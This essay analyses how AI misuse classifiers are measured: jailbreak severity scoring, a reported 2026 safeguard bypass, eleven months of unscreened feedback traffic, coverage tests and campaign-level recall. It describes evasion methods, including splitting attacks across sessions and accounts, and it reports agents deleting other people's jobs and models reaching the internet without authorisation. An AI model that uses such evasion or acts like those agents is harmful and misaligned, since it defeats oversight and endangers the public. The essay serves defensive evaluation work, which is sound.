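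For a model that millions of people can use, the value of seven hours of protection depends partly on how quickly the provider notices and fixes a jailbreak. If someone publishes a new universal jailbreak every 50 days and the provider takes five days to block each one, a public jailbreak is available 10% of the time. Halving either the repair time or the rate of new jailbreaks would reduce that to 5%.

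In 2025, Anthropic expected highly effective public jailbreaks for the weapons topics to be available on at most one day in every five to ten. It could train a new classifier in 30 to 40 minutes and evaluate it in another hour or two, though deployment could add days. Frequently losing access to working jailbreaks would seriously hinder someone who needs months of help. It would hardly affect someone who needs only an afternoon of help, and Anthropic says its protection is weaker against threats requiring only a little guidance. It also wouldn't affect someone who finds a jailbreak and keeps it secret.

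### When one miss outweighs thousands

All of these measures count successes, but successes differ enormously in the harm they cause. For each kind of misuse,

expected harm = number of misses × chance that a miss leads to harm × extra damage if it does.

Suppose a classifier misses 5,000 scam sessions that each cause $1,000 of damage, or $5 million in total. It also misses one session that gives an attacker a 10% chance of carrying out a cyberattack costing $100 million. The expected harm from that one miss is $10 million, twice the total from the scams.

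Recall gives every miss the same weight. In the running example, the classifier catches 90 of 100 harmful sessions. Suppose 99 of the 100 would each cause $1,000 of damage and the other would cause $10 million. Recall is 90% whether or not the classifier catches the $10 million session, but it prevents about 99.9% of the damage if it does and less than 1% if it doesn't.

A classifier may be most likely to miss the most severe cases. A group planning a major attack has more reason than a petty scammer to spend weeks on evasion, and probably has more skill. Recall measured on ordinary misuse could therefore be much higher than recall on the most severe cases.

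The severity of a jailbreak that the classifier misses depends on how much harm it adds beyond what the attacker could have done anyway. If a search engine or another model would have given the same help, the miss adds almost no harm, however alarming the answer looks. Nobody can put reliable dollar values on rare catastrophes, but even a rough severity scale would separate jailbreaks that need fixing immediately from those that can wait.

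### Anthropic's draft severity scale

After restoring access to Fable 5 in July 2026, Anthropic published an early draft of such a scale for cybersecurity. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale uses four scores to assign one of five levels: none (CJS-0), low (CJS-1), medium (CJS-2), high (CJS-3) or critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one before.

Capability gain measures how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools. The top score of 4 is for output that matches expert work or greatly speeds experts up, and that would have severe consequences if misused. The score is lower if the model produces many wrong answers and only an expert could pick out the right ones, because the attacker then has to supply that expertise. If the gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0.

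Breadth is the number of targets, tasks or types of attack that the same method unlocks. A method that works for only one software vulnerability scores zero. A broader method lets an attacker hit more targets and is more likely to cover every step of an operation.

The score for ease of weaponization measures how easily an attacker who already knows a jailbreak can use it. It is high if the jailbreak works on the first or second try, and low if each use takes skilled prompting and many retries. The relevant skill is with language models, not hacking, so a jailbreak could score high even if only a professional hacker can use its output.

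Discoverability is how easily an attacker could obtain the jailbreak. A public jailbreak gets the full score, while one that takes months of specialist work to find, or that a trusted researcher keeps confidential, gets zero. The score can rise overnight if someone posts the jailbreak online, even though neither the jailbreak nor the model has changed.

The sum of the four scores gives a provisional level, which Anthropic can raise but not lower. It might raise the level if the jailbreak has already revealed a critical flaw in widely used software, if no fix is likely soon, or if the jailbreak is more dangerous when combined with another unresolved one.

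Anthropic illustrates capability gain with Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used logging software. The flaw became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when no other tool could, the jailbreak would have received a serious rating because it would have given attackers something new. If a jailbroken model finds the same flaw today, the jailbreak is rated CJS-0 because every security scanner already detects the flaw.

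Adding the scores makes sense if each point multiplies the risk by some factor, because adding points then amounts to multiplying the underlying quantities. This requires a point to represent about the same factor on every axis, which Anthropic hasn't shown. Suppose all four axes run from 0 to 4. A public, effortless and broad method with a capability gain of 1 would score 13, while a confidential method that is just as broad and gives expert-level help but takes some skill to use might score 9.

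The first method might still be the more urgent problem, since anyone can use it. But if it gives attackers only slightly more than they could get elsewhere, a score of 13 may be too high, and the rules don't allow Anthropic to lower the resulting level. This guards against a company playing down a jailbreak after scoring it, at the risk of overstating some minor ones. The draft guards less well against a company choosing low scores to begin with, so outside reviewers should score serious cases separately.

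### The June 2026 bypass

The dispute that led to this draft began three days after Fable 5's release. Amazon researchers had reported a way of prompting the model that bypassed its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, it wrote code showing how to exploit the vulnerability. After learning of the report, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June.

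The order required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using the models, inside and outside the United States. Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day, after almost three weeks offline.

Anthropic considers the bypass minor. In its tests, less capable models, including Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, reproduced the exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the bypass had reached only into the safety margin and exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos-class models apart.

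On the draft scale, those tests suggest a capability gain of zero, which would result in CJS-0 whatever the other three scores are. The same reasoning applies to the present-day Log4Shell case.

The comparison is strong evidence about the vulnerabilities that Amazon's researchers happened to find, but weaker evidence about the method, because trying it only on easier tasks doesn't show that it would fail on harder ones. To measure the method's capability gain, testers would need to use it on tasks that only a Mythos-class model can do. If the classifiers still blocked those tasks, Anthropic's view would be right.

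Independent reporting gives some support to the government's concern but doesn't settle how severe the bypass was. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes the finding as a jailbreak that got past the model's built-in safeguards and, in one case, produced an exploit. The article attributes to Anthropic the claim that the method exposed no unique capabilities.

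There was also a reasonable case for acting before the facts were clear. Anthropic itself says that Mythos 5 finds and exploits vulnerabilities better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5's safeguards kept those abilities from the public. On 12 June the government knew of a report that someone had bypassed them, and Anthropic says it reviewed the evidence over the following two weeks. If the bypass had been universal, waiting for that review could have led to serious harm.

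However, the order was a poor fit for the problem. A jailbreak works for citizens and foreigners alike, so a restriction by nationality would have left many potential attackers with access. The order stopped misuse of the bypass only because Anthropic couldn't separate users by nationality and shut the models down completely. The shutdown also cut off people who were using the models for defence.

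To resolve the dispute, Anthropic worked with the government to train a new classifier, which blocks the reported method in over 99% of cases. In the remaining cases, Anthropic says, the model may give some information, but not enough detail to help an attacker. If that is right, retrying wouldn't help either, but if 0.5% of attempts did produce useful answers, an attacker who made 100 independent attempts would have about a 39% chance of getting at least one.

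According to Anthropic, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. The centre's verdict on the old safeguards supports Anthropic's view that the bypass was minor. It would be stronger evidence if the centre had published its tests, including how long its researchers spent trying to get past the safeguards and what they extracted.

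If the bypass gave attackers nothing they couldn't get from Haiku 4.5, blocking it prevented very little harm and caused more false alarms for programmers during routine coding. The new classifier is easier to justify if further work on the method might have led to more dangerous abilities, or if the classifier was required to bring the model back online.

Anthropic has since promised to give government testers earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards. The testers could then look for bypasses before release and compare any they find with what weaker models can do.

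## Traffic and harm that the count leaves out

A classifier evaluates only the traffic that reaches it, and only what fits in its input at one time. An attacker can therefore evade even a perfect classifier by using a route it doesn't cover or by splitting an attack into sessions that each look harmless, and the activation rate looks normal in both cases.

### Eleven months without biology classifiers

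AI companies pay people to talk to their models and rate the answers on human-feedback platforms, which are separate from the products customers use, and then use the ratings in training. Anthropic disclosed in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that its blocking biology classifiers had not run on any of this traffic from May 2025, when it first deployed models with them, until April 2026. About 50,000 people had access during that time and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web.

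The gap came from a single setting, a marker meant only for internal use that switched off both blocking and logging for this traffic. Reviewers received no flags, and nobody could find dangerous conversations later without going back to the raw transcripts.

Outside vendors vetted these people, most of whom could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic acknowledges that many vendors' checks were too weak to stop even someone seeking a known type of biological or chemical weapon, and that before April 2026 an attacker could probably have got a job at one of them, for example as a red-teamer.

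thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, concludes that someone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may well have gone around them instead of finding a jailbreak. The bounties and expert tests in the previous section measure only how hard it is to get through a classifier that is running.

### Why the activation rate could not reveal the gap

Suppose the million sessions in the running example reach the model by four routes, and the provider's classifier doesn't run on one of them.

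| Access route | Sessions | Examined by a working classifier | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat apps | 700,000 | 700,000 | 100% |
| API | 250,000 | 250,000 | 100% |
| Other companies' cloud platforms | 40,000 | 40,000 | 100% |
| Human-feedback platform | 10,000 | 0 | 0% |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 990,000 | 99% |

Coverage is the share of traffic on each access route that a working classifier examined. A classifier counts as working if it produced a verdict that could trigger a block or reach a log.

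Now suppose 50 of the 100 harmful sessions come through the feedback platform. The classifier catches 90% of the other 50, so it catches 45 in total, and its recall over all traffic is 45% instead of 90%. It also raises about 4,950 false alarms, which makes 4,995 flags. The provider can calculate the activation rate in two ways:

- If it counts the unscreened sessions as quiet, the rate is 4,995 / 1,000,000 = 0.500%.
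- If it leaves them out of the denominator, the rate is 4,995 / 990,000 = 0.505%.

If the classifier ran everywhere, the rate would be 0.509%. Half the harm has moved to a route that nobody checks, but the rate has changed by less than 0.01 percentage points.

A larger unscreened route would lower the first figure more, but the second would still hardly change. Anthropic's gap also began when the classifiers launched, so with no earlier period of full coverage for comparison, even a very low rate would have looked normal.

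### What the later scan could find

To look for misuse during the gap, Anthropic ran Claude Sonnet 5 over every message that people had sent in the affected period, with instructions to flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. The Next Web gives their origins:

| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams, using the same infrastructure | 757 |
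| Deliberate red-teaming exercises | 378 |
| Everything else | 62 |

Staff read all 62 transcripts in the last group and a random sample of 30 red-teaming transcripts. They found no clearly concerning misuse, though a handful of conversations were potentially dual-use. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

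The scan is good evidence against frequent, open misuse. It covered all the messages, so it avoided the sampling problem of random audits. But nobody can say how much harm it missed without knowing its recall. It flagged about 1,200 transcripts, or one for every 111,000 exchanges. A language model that wrongly flagged 0.1% of exchanges would have produced 133,000 false alarms. The scan therefore probably applied a strict standard, which tends to miss more harm.

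If Anthropic knows which red-teaming exercises sought dangerous biological information, it can check what share of them the scan flagged. Flagging 378 of 400 would be far more reassuring than flagging 378 of 4,000.

The scan was also limited to users' messages, so it could have missed conversations in which harmless-looking questions led to dangerous answers.

An attacker with a vendor job could also have hidden in the red-teaming traffic. Even if all 30 sampled transcripts were harmless, up to about 35 of the 378 red-teaming transcripts could still have been harmful, at the 95% confidence level. Reading more of them would help only a little, because a request from an attacker posing as a red-teamer can look identical to one from a real red-teamer.

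Short conversations are less reassuring if one person had many of them. A weapon would probably require dozens of answers, and a contractor could have collected them in separate chats.

### The revised risk rating

Anthropic's previous risk report, from February 2026, rated the risk from non-novel chemical and biological weapons as very low, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic has since raised that rating to low and writes that the February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface".

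Anthropic had found no clear misuse, so the new rating mainly reflects lower confidence in its safeguards. The company says the discovery makes it more likely that there are similar problems it doesn't know about. This reasoning is sound, because if a gap of this size can last eleven months, smaller ones can too.

Other incidents support Anthropic's concern, because it often learned of gaps by chance or from outsiders. In April 2026, an outside tip revealed that a few contractors had exploited a flaw to obtain an API key that gave them access to several models, including about two weeks of Mythos Preview without classifiers to block biology requests. thezvi also reports that an employee whose AI use wasn't monitored started a group of unmonitored agents. Anthropic noticed only because the agents deleted other people's jobs, apparently by accident.

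Reviews of old records can also miss incidents. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cybersecurity evaluations in which its models had reached the open internet without authorisation. Anthropic began its review two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure, according to a letter to the company from the office of US Representative Casar. A fourth case, from January, emerged only in August. The Next Web gave the scale of the search in its headline, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*.

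Anthropic deserves credit for publishing these failures. It says it did so partly so that other developers would check for the same gaps. The Next Web found no comparable disclosure from a rival, but that doesn't mean rivals have better coverage.

### How to test coverage

The most direct test is to plant requests that the classifier should block, send them by every route, and check that it blocks them, logs them and alerts reviewers. A single planted request will reveal a route with no coverage, but detecting intermittent failures takes more. By the rule of three, 3,000 planted requests without a failure show with 95% confidence that the classifier misses at most 0.1% of such requests on that route. The classifier must reliably block the planted requests when it is running, because otherwise a miss could be due to poor recall rather than poor coverage.

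Someone also has to know what should happen and check that it does. Red-teamers were already sending dangerous requests through Anthropic's feedback platforms, but the gap stayed open for eleven months. They may not have found it odd to get answers, since their job was to test the model itself.

Planted requests should also come from accounts with the same settings as real users. If a provider marks its tests as internal traffic, the marker could switch off the classifier on a route where it normally works. It would be worse if the tests passed on a specially configured account while real users on the same route went unchecked.

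A provider can also set an alert for any route that records no triggers. At an activation rate of 0.5%, a route with 600 sessions has only a 5% chance of producing no flags, and one with 10,000 sessions should produce about 50. Anthropic's feedback platforms produced no flags in 133 million exchanges. Even at the 0.05% rate that Cunningham and colleagues later measured on real traffic, that many exchanges would have produced about 66,500 flags.

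This alert takes little effort to run, but it can miss a route whose logging is off. That route may not appear in the classifier's records, and a missing row is easier to overlook than a row with a zero. The list of routes should therefore come from another source, such as billing records. The alert also misses partial failures, because a route that loses half its coverage still produces flags.

A provider can catch partial failures by reconciling the classifier's verdicts with a count of the exchanges its models served, taken from records that don't depend on the classifier. This requires logging every verdict, including passes. Each entry needs only an identifier, a time, the classifier's version and a score, so the provider doesn't have to keep any conversations.

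The provider should match each exchange to a verdict in the log instead of comparing totals. Suppose the models served a million exchanges and the log contains a million verdicts, but 10,000 of those verdicts are duplicates from automatic retries. The totals are equal even though 10,000 exchanges have no verdict.

Reconciliation would not reveal a broken classifier that passes everything, because every exchange would still have a verdict. Planted requests would reveal it immediately, so it makes sense to run both tests.

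### Planned exemptions and sampling

Some low coverage is deliberate. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) gives qualifying security professionals three tiers of access with "reduced blocking classifiers". A provider's coverage figures should separate exemptions like these from traffic that went unchecked for no known reason. Otherwise, readers could mistake an accidental gap for a deliberate exemption.

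A classifier can still run in shadow mode on traffic that is exempt from blocking, logging what it flags without blocking anything. If Anthropic had done this on its feedback platforms, contractors could have worked without interruptions while reviewers still received the flags.

Providers may also check only a sample of some traffic. Anthropic does this when monitoring its own staff's use of models for signs of model misbehavior. According to thezvi, one monitor covers 25% of potentially impactful actions by common coding agents, but only 0.2% of some other internal API traffic is covered. Someone with 50 relevant exchanges is almost certain to have at least one examined at the 25% rate, but the chance is under 10% at the 0.2% rate.

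thezvi also criticises Anthropic for leaving some categories unmonitored, such as steps in which the model uses no tools. He proposes giving every output a small random chance of review, however harmless it seems. The same idea would suit misuse classifiers. A route with 0.2% coverage will eventually reveal frequent misuse, but one with no coverage never will.

### Harm that no single session reveals

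Full coverage doesn't help if no single session looks harmful. For example, Anthropic's September 2026 threat report describes an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which AI agents divided the work and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

In such an operation, one session might list the software on a company's public servers, another might check whether a password works, and a third might write a script to copy a database. Security testers and administrators also do all of these things. Someone can recognize the attack only by seeing that the password was stolen and that the same steps are under way at dozens of unrelated companies.

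All of these sessions are harmful by the first section's definition because the user wants help doing harm. But a classifier that reads one session at a time cannot detect this. If the operation used 1,000 sessions that looked like ordinary administration, a classifier with a false-positive rate of 0.5% would flag about five, as it would for any 1,000 harmless sessions, so the activation rate would not change.

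Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, which Anthropic opened to businesses in November 2026, is meant to detect misuse "spread across many requests" (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse*). Anthropic's older safeguards for customers with zero data retention screened each request separately. The new system also automatically monitors for patterns across a customer's stored requests.

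The customer's security team can add the resulting alerts, which contain no prompts or responses, to its other security monitoring. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, the system can also detect AI agents that go beyond what their users intended, for example by exploiting a software flaw to get into a database.

This design should work well against a stolen key, a malicious employee or an out-of-control agent, because the customer wants to stop all of them. It is weaker if the customer is the attacker, since the security team that reviews the conversations would then work for the attacker. An operation that uses accounts at several companies could also go undetected unless the monitoring connects activity across customers.

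At the start of the public beta, the system was available through Anthropic's own platform, Amazon and Google, but not yet through Microsoft Foundry. A provider could therefore check every individual request on a route without checking for patterns across requests.

### Recall by actor or campaign

An actor is a person or group behind some harmful activity, and a campaign is a connected set of actions towards one goal, perhaps by several actors. The formula for recall stays the same, but the unit changes:

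campaign recall = harmful campaigns identified / all harmful campaigns.

Recall can differ greatly depending on whether it is measured by session or by actor. Suppose one scam operation is behind 91 of the 100 harmful sessions in the running example, and nine other people have one session each. If the classifier catches 90 of the scam operation's sessions and nothing else, its recall is 90% by session but 10% by actor, and the nine people it missed may include the most dangerous person on the platform.

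Recall can also be much higher when measured by actor than by session, because each session gives the provider another chance to detect misuse. Suppose a weak classifier flags 10% of harmful sessions and 0.5% of harmless ones, and flags are independent. Ten malicious accounts and 20,000 harmless ones each have 50 sessions. The provider could investigate accounts after one flag or wait for three.

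| Investigate an account after | Malicious accounts found, of 10 | Harmless accounts investigated | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 flag | about 10 | about 4,400 | 0.2% |
| 3 flags | about 9 | about 41 | 18% |

The classifier misses nine in ten harmful sessions. If the provider waits until an account has three flags before investigating it, it still finds about nine of the ten malicious accounts, and investigators have to check only about 50 accounts.

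In practice, flags on harmless accounts cluster too. Famulare, the disease modeller whose sessions nearly all triggered Fable 5's safeguards, would reach three flags in a day. An attacker can also spread 50 sessions over 25 accounts, leaving two per account, too few to reach three flags. If every session looks harmless, the classifier flags the attacker's sessions no more often than anyone else's, and waiting for three flags would find only about 0.2% of malicious accounts. To find the others, the provider needs evidence that connects sessions, such as the same stolen password appearing in several.

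Campaign recall should also account for how early the provider discovers each attack. A provider that discovers an attack after two of 50 targets have been reached has prevented far more harm than one that discovers it after 49, yet both are successes in a simple count. Providers could instead report the share of campaigns they stopped before attackers stole any data, or the average share of targets that attackers had reached by the time they were discovered.

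### Why campaigns are hard to label

To calculate recall by campaign, someone has to decide which sessions belong together. The September report describes several groups that Anthropic suspects of working with ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data and demanding payment. Anthropic concluded from the groups' methods and aims that they were part of one operation, although they appeared to be separate and had their own tools and ways of working. Suppose there were five groups and a provider caught four. Its recall would be 80% if it counted groups, but either 100% or zero if it counted operations, depending on whether catching most of an operation counts as catching it.

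Accounts don't reliably separate attackers from everyone else, either. For about three weeks, one attacker used an API key stolen from a victim to attack other organisations. Labelling everything sent with that key as malicious would mislabel any legitimate work its owner was doing at the same time. One attacker also claimed to have collected genuine rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting security flaws to two companies he had broken into and extorted. A reviewer who saw only the work on those reports could reasonably have taken him for an honest researcher.

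Sometimes the evidence that a request is harmful lies outside the request itself. OpenAI (2025) banned accounts that had used its models to prepare applications for remote jobs. The accounts' behaviour matched schemes that others had publicly linked to North Korea, but OpenAI couldn't determine the users' locations or nationalities. Help with a job application is harmless unless the applicant is lying about who they are, and the text of the request may not show that.

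In another case, OpenAI found accounts writing social media posts and biographies for the supposed staff of three organisations focused on geopolitics. The text matched posts on X, and the people behind the accounts had separately described the organisations as fronts for collecting intelligence. A reviewer who read only one biography would have had little reason to label it harmful.

Biology is harder still, because even a complete record may not reveal intent. Anthropic found about 35 potentially concerning "distinct research efforts" in 30 days of activity, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic says it blocked possible attempts to use AI to develop bioweapons*. The five cases it described in detail involved working scientists who had got around regional restrictions and disguised the purpose of their research. One wanted help with a grant application for work on how the chikungunya virus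 spreads and evades immunity. Anthropic could not be certain whether any of the scientists intended harm.

Capital FM's *Anthropic blocks possible attempt to use AI to make biological weapons* (2026) quotes Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, who told the New York Times that the situation was "incredibly nuanced". Hiding the purpose of the research is suspicious, but a scientist might do it to get past a classifier that keeps blocking legitimate work, or to use a model that isn't available in their country.

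Such uncertainty can make a recall figure almost meaningless. Suppose a classifier had flagged 28 of the 35 efforts. If all 35 were harmful, its recall was 80%. If only five were, its recall could be anything from 0% to 100%, depending on how many of those five it flagged. Defining the target by topic would give a usable recall figure, but that figure would measure how much risky research the classifier catches, rather than how many attempts to build weapons.

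Simulated campaigns avoid the labelling problem because the provider knows which sessions belong to them. Red-teamers could carry out an attack on test systems over several weeks, dividing the work among accounts and mixing it with ordinary requests. Each simulation takes a lot of effort, so there would be few. If the provider detected 18 out of 20, its estimated campaign recall would be 90%, with a 95% interval from 70% to 97%. The campaigns should vary in how they divide the work, because 20 versions of one plan would mostly show whether the provider can detect that plan.
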